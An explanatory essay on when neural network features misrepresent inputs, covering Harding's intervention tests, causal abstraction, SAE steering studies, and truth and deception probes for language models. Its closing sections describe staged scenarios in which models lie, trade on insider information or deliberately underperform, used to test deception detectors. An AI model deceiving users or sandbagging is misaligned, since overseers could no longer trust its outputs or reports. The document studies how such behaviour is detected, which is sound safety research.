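Several readers of the dialogue proposed other standards of error. One suggests that a firing is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone shines a torch on the animal and it turns out to be a cow. An observer who confidently expected a horse was wrong, but one who thought brown fur and black and white patches equally likely was not, and for her the state meant "horse, or cow at night". On this view, the image generator was wrong if it filled in a mane and correct if it left both possibilities open.

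This standard doesn't depend on history, so it applies to Swampman. It also relies on a network's outputs, which researchers can measure. But it assumes that we already know what an output predicts. That is usually clear at the last layer, where the training task determines what the numbers are for, but much less clear for a feature in the middle of the network. A prediction can also turn out badly without being a mistake, as when someone gives rain a 30 per cent chance and it rains.

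Another commenter defends functions but would determine them by later selection instead of past selection. If none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against taking one for a horse, so past selection gives no reason to call the response a malfunction. But if a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the response then goes away, this later correction marks it as an error. If the response instead survives later selection, the detector was for horses and cows at night all along.

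Historical theories leave a gap because many puzzling misfires happen on inputs unlike anything in the training set. Whether such a firing is an error more plausibly depends on whether further training on these inputs would remove it than on whether developers actually do that training. Otherwise, today's firing would be an error if they retrained the model next month but would have no status if they deleted it, which would be strange. The result of further training depends on the labels and loss the developers would use, so the standard of error comes from those choices.

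A third objection is that training may not push any single component to represent something sensible. A network could recognise objects perfectly with a component for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", so long as it had enough such components and combined them well. Another reader notes that later layers may correct a feature's errors.

The mathematics of training partly supports this. Training changes a weight $w$ inside a feature according to

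$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $a$ is the feature's activation. The left-hand side says how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. Training does therefore act on individual components, but only through $\partial L/\partial a$, the effect of the feature's activation on the loss with the rest of the network as it is. If later layers cancel the response to cows at night, this effect is close to zero and nothing pushes the feature to change. It has then been shaped to be useful alongside its neighbours, which need not make it a detector of horses. The evidence that most neurons in one large model have a single main job suggests that training often produces sensible components anyway, but that is a finding about particular networks and no general rule.

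Petersen himself raises a doubt about language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we call the sentence false, but we would say the same if it appeared in Wikipedia, which has no beliefs. The philosophers wanted a system that could be wrong by its own standard, without readers to judge it. A language model's own standard seems to be how well it predicts text, and by that standard a model that continues a flat-earther's essay with more flat-earth claims is doing well.

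A story might say that Tom sees a horse by the fence at night and finds out at dawn that it was a cow. A horse feature that fires at the first mention of the horse helps the model predict the next few words, so it is right by the standard of prediction, even though there was never a horse. By the same standard, the feature is wrong if it fires on a passage about a cow and makes "neighed" more likely where the next word is "mooed", because the model has then made an error about the text. Developers also train many models further by rewarding correct answers, which may add a standard that concerns the world.

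A researcher who knows that a model treats cows at night as horses can predict what it will do, whatever name she gives the feature. But that knowledge doesn't tell her whether the behaviour is a fault that more training ought to remove. Some readers think that interpretability only needs the prediction, and so can do without distinguishing wrong firings from those that are part of a feature's meaning.

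### When most firings are false alarms

A feature that is usually wrong about horses may still mean "horse", depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose that missing a horse costs nine points and a false alarm costs one. For a picture with probability $p$ of showing a horse, staying silent costs $9p$ on average and firing costs $1 - p$. Firing is better when

$$9p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.1$$

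The best possible detector therefore fires whenever the chance of a horse is above 10 per cent. How often it is wrong depends on how many doubtful pictures there are. Imagine a collection in which the available evidence sorts 10,000 pictures into three groups:

| What the detector can see | Pictures | Horses among them |
|---|---|---|
| A clear view of a horse-like animal | 50 | 49 |
| A dim view of a large animal | 300 | 45 |
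| Anything else | 9,650 | 6 |

In the dim pictures the chance of a horse is 15 per cent, so the detector should fire on them. It then raises 256 false alarms and misses 6 horses, for a penalty of 310 points. If it fired only on the clear pictures, it would raise one false alarm but miss 51 horses, for a penalty of 460. Firing on the dim pictures too is therefore better, even though it gives a precision of only 27 per cent. If a miss and a false alarm each counted one point, firing only on the clear pictures would be better, with a penalty of 52 points instead of 262.

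Beavers are in a similar position, because ignoring a real danger can be fatal, while an unnecessary dive does little harm. Mendelovici argues more generally that an animal's danger signal may be a false alarm most of the time and still mean "danger".

Roche and Sober reach a related conclusion, that selection can favour states that are often wrong over states that are never wrong. They imagine a frog with a single state for "fly or pellet", which is never wrong but leads the frog to eat both. Another frog has separate states for flies and pellets and often confuses them. Suppose pellets are five times as common as flies, eating a fly gains 2 points and eating a pellet loses 80. The second frog does better even if it confuses flies and pellets 90 per cent of the time, because it leaves a tenth of the pellets alone. So we shouldn't choose a feature's content just because it makes most of the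 firings correct.

However, the example with 256 false alarms doesn't prove that the detector means "horse". It might mean "at least a one-in-ten chance of a horse", in which case none of those alarms was an error. Ordinary training can favour a meaning like this. Many classifiers are trained to minimise a loss equal to $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. On the dim pictures, a network that gives "horse" a probability of 15 per cent has an average loss of about 0.42, compared with 3.33 for one that gives 98 per cent. If later layers respond to a firing by raising the odds of a horse a little, "possible horse" describes the feature better. If they process the picture as though a horse were certainly there, the feature means "horse" and was wrong about the cow.

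## How can an experiment tell an error from a wider meaning?

Whether the horse feature's firing on the cow was an error seems to depend on how later layers use it. Researchers can study this by changing an activation partway through a run and watching the output. Harding (2023) works out which changes would show that an internal state misrepresents an input in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

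### Three criteria for a representation

Harding imagines that the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher in this example suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, she needs to know what it would mean for the model to treat a word as a verb.

Cut the network in two at the layer of interest. The earlier layers turn an input $s$ into an activation $\mathbf{h}(s)$, and the later layers turn the activation into an output. The network has a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. There is also a property $Z$, such as a word's part of speech or the presence of a horse, with a true value for each input. The layer's activations represent $Z$ if they meet three criteria:

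- **Information:** the activations carry information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activation for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$.

Harding presents these as building blocks that different theories of content can share, so followers of Millikan and of Neander could both adopt the tests. Use helps explain why the network succeeds at the task, and misrepresentation helps explain why it sometimes fails.

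### Turning the criteria into tests

The test for information is a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. If each input has one right answer, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\log_2 g_{\text{true}}(\mathbf{h}(s))$$

where $N$ is the number of test inputs and $g_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. A low loss guarantees a certain amount of information, because on average

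$$I(Z;\mathbf{h}) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid \mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the pictures show horses, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a picture shows a horse.

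To test for use, the researcher removes some of the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Her change to the activation, $a$, has to make the probe less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(\mathbf{h}(s)))\big) > H\big(g(\mathbf{h}(s))\big)$$

$H$ is now the entropy of the probe's answer, which is highest when the probe gives every value of the property the same probability. For example, lowering the probability of a horse from 90 to 60 per cent raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so the inequality has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly read it as they do. If the change affected only one probe, the later layers might still get the information in another way.

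The change must also leave other properties alone. For each other property $Y$, with its own probes $g_Y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(\mathbf{h}(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(\mathbf{h}(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 if they are the same.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the truth. If $p_Z(s)$ is the true value, written as a set of probabilities, then every plausible probe must satisfy

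$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(a(\mathbf{h}(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(\mathbf{h}(s))\big)$$

If there is no horse in the picture, the researcher changes the activation so that each probe gives "no horse" a higher probability than before. The same control condition applies. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property by Harding's definition. In the BERT example, the researcher changes the activation so that the probes give "noun" a higher probability for "waltzes". If her explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

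A layer whose activations carry no information about horses cannot misrepresent them. It merely fails to represent them.

### Four possible results for the cow at night

Suppose the horse feature's layer has passed the tests for information and use on ordinary pictures, and the feature then fires on a picture of a cow at night. A researcher changes the layer's activation until the horse probes predict "no horse", while the probes for size, outline and darkness barely change. The table gives invented values for the classifier's probabilities of "horse" and "cow" and for its loss, $-\ln P(\text{cow})$.

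| What later layers do with the firing | Horse / cow before | Horse / cow after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the animal as a horse | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 3.00, 0.22 |
| Hedge between horse and cow | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.08 / 0.88 | 0.73, 0.13 |
| Cancel the firing | 0.04 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Ignore the firing | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 1.61, 1.61 |

If the later layers treat the animal as a horse and correcting the state fixes the answer, the firing was an error, because the state led the network to a confident false answer.

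If they hedge, "horse, or cow at night" describes the firing better, and the cow fits that description. But correcting the state lowers the loss in this case too, so the definition taken literally would count the state as a misrepresentation. A correction can also supply information that the state never had. A detective who suspects two people equally will do better once someone clears one of them, although she had not accused the wrong person. The researcher therefore has to look at the answer before the correction as well as the improvement.

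She could also switch the feature off without pushing the probes towards "no horse". If the firing was evidence for either animal, both "horse" and "cow" should become less likely, and answers such as "shed" more likely. If it was evidence only for a horse, "horse" should become less likely and "cow" more likely.

When later layers cancel the firing, perhaps because another feature has detected horns, the misfire is local. The feature represented a horse that wasn't there, but the model did not classify the cow as a horse. The researcher can check this by also removing the horn signal. If the answer changes to "horse", and correcting the horse state changes it back, the horn signal had been overriding the firing. Correcting the horse state lowers the loss slightly even with the horn signal in place. Harding holds that whether a component represents something is a matter of degree, and that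 the threshold should depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

If the later layers don't use the firing, it is not the reason for a wrong answer like the one in the table. The result therefore doesn't support calling the firing a mistake by the model.

### Does the test presuppose its answer?

The researcher had to choose a property before she could begin. If she chooses "horse", the true value for the cow at night is "no". If she chooses "horse, or cow at night", the true value is "yes", which the probes for that property already favour. Pushing them further towards "yes" would, if anything, make a network that treats the animal as a horse more confident of its wrong answer. By this test, the state therefore misrepresents "horse" but not "horse, or cow at night". These results are compatible because each shows only whether the state would be wrong if it represented that property.

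The test for use can't easily separate the two properties either. In the earlier collection of 10,000 pictures, they differ only on the 20 cows at night. Almost any change that makes probes less certain about one property will make them less certain about the other, so the control condition fails whichever one she tries to remove. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which of two correlated properties a state represents.

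The network's answers give her more evidence. If the network treats the animal as a horse, it has made a mistake whichever meaning the feature has. Either the feature was wrong, or the later layers drew the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment cannot show which, and Millikan's and Neander's theories would imply different answers.

Hedging is also harder to recognise than the even split in the table suggests. In the earlier collection, 75 per cent of the horse feature's firings were on horses and 19 per cent on cows at night, so a network with only the firing to go on should answer with those probabilities. When the picture shows a cow at night, that answer favours the wrong animal, but it is still the best response to a state that means "horse, or cow at night". The researcher should compare the network's confidence with how often each animal occurs when the feature fires, across many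 pictures. By this standard, the probability of 0.90 for "horse" in the table is too high, but not by much.

The result also depends on the task. If the classifier only has to separate animals from vehicles, correcting the horse state will not improve its answer, so the same firing will not count as a misrepresentation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to building the task into the criteria. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how she makes one particular trip. Likewise, a horse feature should help explain everything the network does that concerns horses. This is a fair objection to a general theory of representation, but Harding wants to explain outputs on particular tasks. A researcher can reduce the dependence on any one task by repeating the correction on several tasks in which horses matter.

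### When success is hard to define

For a classifier, the loss is an obvious measure of success. With language models, sometimes the input doesn't even give the true value of the property. Harding imagines giving GPT-3 the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asking who was unwell. The model answers "the patient", but if "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". The model may represent the doctor as male, but the sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex, so there is no true value to move the model's state towards.

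In the story about Tom, who mistakes a cow for a horse at night, we know that the animal is a cow but not what counts as success for the model. Correcting the horse state early in the story would make the model worse at predicting the next few words, but it might help it answer questions about what was really by the fence. As Harding notes, language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as another stage.

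Yetman also argues that true representations need not lead to success, nor false ones to failure. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down relative to the compass will get lost every time. A map that is accurate only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them. A correction test can go wrong for the same reasons. If the later layers have learned to compensate for a false state, correcting that state will make the output worse, and the test will not detect the error.

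Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions. He counts a state as representing something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions help to decide whether the network has a horse representation, but not whether it was wrong about the cow, so anyone studying misfires still needs a further test like Harding's.

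### How an intervention can mislead

The control condition is hard to meet because properties share the same activations. Suppose the horse direction is (1, 0), the direction for large animals is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0.5). Removing the horse component leaves (0, 0.5) but also lowers the reading for large animals from 1.1 to 0.3. If the answer changes, it may be because the network no longer detects a large animal.

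One existing method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe for a property, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the property. Harding points out that this can remove too little, because a nonlinear probe may still recover the property, and also too much, because it changes the readings for every property whose direction overlaps with a removed one. Since no experimenter can control for every property, Harding suggests controlling for those that appear in some plausible explanation of the behaviour, and comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

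An intervention can even repair an answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind by Makelov and colleagues, and a two-number version shows how it works. The first number is 1 when the network detects a horse and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0 on natural pictures, although a value of −1 would make the later layers answer "cow". The cow at night produces (1, 0), and a cow in daylight produces (−1, 0). The researcher notices that these activations differ along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{d} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and gives the night picture the daylight picture's value along it:

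$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\mathbf{d} = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The network now answers "cow" because the intervention activated a dormant part of it, and the horse signal had no effect on the original answer. The new answer still makes it look as if the signal caused the original error. To avoid that mistaken conclusion, the researcher needs to trace how the correction reaches the output and check that the same path is active on unaltered pictures.

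The opposite problem is redundancy. Removing one copy of the horse information may change nothing if the network has another. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, gives this as a reason for strengthening or reversing latents instead of ablating them one at a time. But strengthening a latent can push the activation outside its normal range, so the study relies on the direction and consistency of an effect rather than its exact size.

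A measured effect of zero may also be an artefact of the arithmetic. In an audit of toy models, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a latent that pointed in the opposite direction from its matching concept. Turning the latent up pushed the output below zero, but the model's last step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

"Nothing changes" is therefore the weakest of the four results. It is more convincing if the researcher removes every known copy together and tries changes in both directions. Harding also suggests measuring the effect on the prediction that can be read from each later layer, since the many layers in between may erase an effect before it reaches the final output.

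### Meaning from a place in an algorithm

The causal abstraction approach does not test one property at a time. Researchers propose a whole algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle used to test abstract thinking in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. A simple algorithm solves it with two intermediate variables:

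1. $B_1$ records whether the first two objects match.
2. $B_2$ records whether the last two objects match.
3. The answer is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.

Suppose a network sees two circles, then a star and a moon, and correctly answers "no". The researcher takes the part of the network that she thinks corresponds to $B_2$ and replaces its state with one recorded when the last two objects matched. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". In general, the match is exact if

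$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ in the set under study. $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. The function $\omega$ turns a change to the network into the corresponding change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing and running the network, then translating the result, must give the same values as changing and running the algorithm.

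Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which this algorithm matched a network trained on the puzzle. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in groups of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the activation space. The part of that space that corresponds to $B_2$ has the content "the last two objects match", because it plays the same role in the network as $B_2$ does in the algorithm.

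A misfire can count as an error when an algorithm matches the network's behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose that for one pair of different objects, the network goes into the state it normally has for matching objects and then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents these objects as the same. The standard is the algorithm that fits nearly all of the network's behaviour, and the misrepresentation is a local departure from it. Similarly, if a network's horse state plays the role of the variable "horse" on all pictures except those of cows at night, its state for a cow at night is wrong in the same sense.

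The disjunction problem here becomes a choice between algorithms. A second algorithm could have a variable that is the same as $B_2$ except that it also takes the value "match" for the one awkward pair. This algorithm fits the network perfectly, and strictly speaking it is the one the network carries out. According to Geiger and colleagues, whether an intermediate state can misrepresent anything seems to depend on whether we may prefer a less accurate algorithm.

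One reason they suggest for doing so is that the simpler algorithm may predict more about new cases. Another is that a larger system containing the network may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. Simplicity is a good reason to ignore a single odd pair, but a weaker reason to ignore the response to cows at night, because "horse, or cow at night" is only slightly more complicated than "horse" and will better predict what the network does with the next cow at night. The case for "horse" is stronger if we want to predict how the network will change and the planned retraining would remove only the response to cows at night.

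Researchers also have to restrict how they translate network states into variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a match would not be evidence of what a particular state means. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily use information in that form. Geiger and colleagues consider it more important that the match holds for new inputs. If a researcher finds the horse variable using photographs taken in fields, swapping its values should also have the predicted effects when the pictures show horses in stables.

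### Do features chosen by activation have the expected effects?

Testing a feature's effects takes more work than looking at its activations, so researchers often choose a feature by what activates it and expect its effects to match. Several recent experiments measure how often its effects do match.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives SAE latents two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most when the model's final step is applied to it. The input score is the fraction of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises, with some weight given to its rank.

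The researchers scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Latents in early layers typically had high input scores, those in late layers typically had high output scores, and few had both. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and with moderate amplification the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

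The "primary" latent seems to make the model continue as if the word were there, which is what we would expect of a state that stands for an input. The output score does not measure this effect, so a low score does not mean that the model ignores a latent. The score is more useful for steering, which means changing activations to push a model's output towards a chosen concept. On a standard benchmark, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues emphasise an improvement of two to three times, but that is relative to lower scores from an earlier study. Tests of outputs can also be unreliable, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the one they used on their labels fairly noisy.

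Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked more directly whether activations predict effects. They used SAEs for four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language or completing a pattern. For each latent, they fitted a line relating the activation along its direction at the last token to the log-probability of the right answer across many prompts. The slope gives a prediction of how much the output should change when someone edits the latent. They compared it with a prediction from the model's gradient:

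$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{h})\big]$$

Here $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ is the edit, $F$ is the standardised log-probability of the right answer, and $\nabla F$ lists the rate at which $F$ changes with each number in the activation. The gradient comes from the model's own computation, while the slope comes only from correlations across prompts.

They then made the edits. For small steering steps, the gradient was almost exactly right, and the actual effects were less than 1 per cent of what the slopes implied. They also set single latents to zero and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change:

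| Model | Right direction, from the gradient | Right direction, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 per cent | 35 per cent |

The right-hand column looks worse than guessing, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong whenever there was any change. The slope uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for latents that fire only on earlier ones. Probes that averaged over positions removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall. The gradient's prediction was also usually far off at five times a latent's highest observed activation.

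An example from Guo and colleagues shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because the numbers differ only when someone intervenes. A horse feature could likewise correlate with the answer "horse" on every picture without contributing to it.

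Activation is more informative when researchers select for consistency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that fired on at least 90 per cent of the prompts in a task, such as copying the word that followed a random sequence when that sequence appears again. They set each group of latents to zero, then did the same to comparison groups of equal size whose latents were similarly active. Removing the chosen group reduced accuracy more in all twelve combinations of task and SAE. In one case, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing comparison groups left it at 94 per cent on average. These tests show that the groups matter, but a particular latent in a group might still be unnecessary.

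Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in many prompts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a latent always had the same effect on the output, these changes would point in roughly the same direction. They did so for only 3 of the 239 latents from the tasks that relied on the prompt, and for 25 of the about 10,600 latents linked to facts about countries that had enough data. A latent that helps with copying may promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, although it does the same job in both. The researchers warn that a latent whose effects fall into several groups does not necessarily have several meanings, since the groups may reflect differences between the prompts. All these results come from one layer of one model.

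Daylight pictures are therefore a poor guide to how the horse feature affects the answer when it fires on a cow at night. The feature may push the answer strongly towards "horse" when the rest of the picture fits a horse, but hardly at all when another feature has detected horns. The researcher therefore has to make her correction on the pictures where the feature misfires.

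## What are truth and deception probes detecting when they fire on the wrong inputs?

It rarely matters much whether a feature stands for "horse" or for "horse, or cow at night". The accuracy of the labels "true" and "deceptive" matters more, because researchers hope to use probes for them to catch a language model writing something that its own internal states contradict. Researchers label a probe according to how its training examples were sorted, so the probe may instead detect any other property that divides the examples in the same way.

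### The first truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". Each probe had good accuracy on a subject left out of its training data. According to Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell spoke of extracting the model's "internal belief".

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. The probes were right on 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements, but on only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on data that included the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements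 rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

The probe may be detecting closely associated words rather than truth, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". But a probe that ignored "not" completely would get negated statements backwards and score about 18 per cent, so word association can explain only part of the drop.

A second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no truth labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

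$$L = \big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The probe's loss has two terms. The first is small when the probabilities it gives a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. These outputs make both terms nearly zero, but the probe had learned to distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones, rather than true sentences from false ones.

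Neither more logical constraints nor truth labels would ensure that a probe detects truth rather than a property that correlates with it. A probe for whether a statement is both true and commonly believed can be as coherent as a probe for truth, because the probability that a statement is both and the probability that it is not both always sum to 1. Truth labels have to be beyond dispute, and undisputed statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and present in textbooks. A probe for "true or asserted in textbooks" would therefore do just as well on them.

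### New datasets and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their opposites. They were particularly interested in whether probes might detect likely text instead of truth, a possibility that Levinstein and Herrmann's tests had not isolated. A true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is usually also a likely one. But LLaMA-2-70B still assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and log-probability were therefore correlated at 0.85 for the affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated ones.

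The researchers also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements were unlikely. But probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than" and "smaller than") were right on more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations in the two larger models, which likelihood alone cannot explain.

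Comparing layers helps explain the earlier failures with negation. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may first represent something like close association and only later something more like truth.

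They then tested whether the model uses these directions. The prompt asked whether a Spanish translation was true or false, and the researchers added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The three values of $D$ are for false statements after the change, false statements left alone, and true statements. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths.

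In LLaMA-2-13B, intervening with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85. A direction from logistic regression on the same data had an effect of only 0.33, although the two directions classified the translations about equally well. But the difference-of-averages direction from the likely-text data had an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so the intervention could not separate truth from likelihood well. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

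### Four criteria for a belief

In a follow-up, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on statements whose truth the model should know.
- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent, work for combinations of statements, and survive rewording.
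- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the state as a belief to determine its output.

A misfire can count against different criteria, depending on the probe's other firings. If a truth probe fires on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the problem is coherence. If it misfires only on statements about chemistry, the problem is uniformity. If it fires on a false statement but the model's answers never depend on that statement being true, the problem is use. Every misfire on a well-known fact lowers accuracy, but one or two are compatible with belief, because beliefs can be false. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here.

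Suppose a truth probe fires on the popular misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains. It does not fire on the negation, and the model's advice about brain training relies on the claim. The model then seems to hold a false belief, although the probe may instead be detecting that the claim is commonly believed. If a misfire doesn't meet criteria like these, it is evidence against interpreting those activations as the model's beliefs, but the model may still have beliefs that another probe could detect.

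Information alone isn't enough without use, as in Harding's criterion of the same name. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper gives the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast prices well by reversing what he says, but her forecasts are not his opinions, and he doesn't act on them.

Testing whether a model uses a feature is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. We therefore also need to know what the model is trying to do, which deception probes are supposed to detect.

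### What sets off deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues describe a widely used method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They train a probe to tell the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true. In staged cases of insider trading and deliberate underperformance, these probes had an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every deceptive answer scored lower than every honest one.

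The probes also fired on fiction and harmless role play. According to a 2024 study by Natarajan and colleagues, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, related classifiers mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

In another case, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to answers that depart from the assigned role, which would make "out of role" a rival to "deceptive" as an interpretation of what it detects.

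On ten sets of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe's average AUROC was 0.69. It was 0.98 for a game in which the model had been told to lie, but only 0.37 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. Across 2,000 probes trained in different ways, the choice of instruction pair explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained less than 3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive. The result shows that instructions matter much more than subject matter, but a model can represent an instruction to deceive without intending to mislead anyone.

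The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* missed many cases once the researchers limited its false alarms, and a broader detector that also covered concealment and equivocation did worse. It caught 35.9 per cent of the deceptive records when false alarms were limited to 2 per cent of neutral turns. That limit applies to single turns, so if false alarms were independent, a harmless record of 20 turns would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one.

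### A concept in the text or a state of the model

Some of these false alarms may be correct detections of something else. A model summarising a fraud trial has to represent deception in order to write about it, but it isn't deceiving anyone. "Deceptive" could name at least four properties, which come apart in ordinary cases:

| What the model writes | False | Contradicts the model's belief | Meant to mislead | About deception |
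|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary of a fraud trial | No | No | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lines for a flat-earther in a story | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True but misleading answer | No | No | Yes | No |
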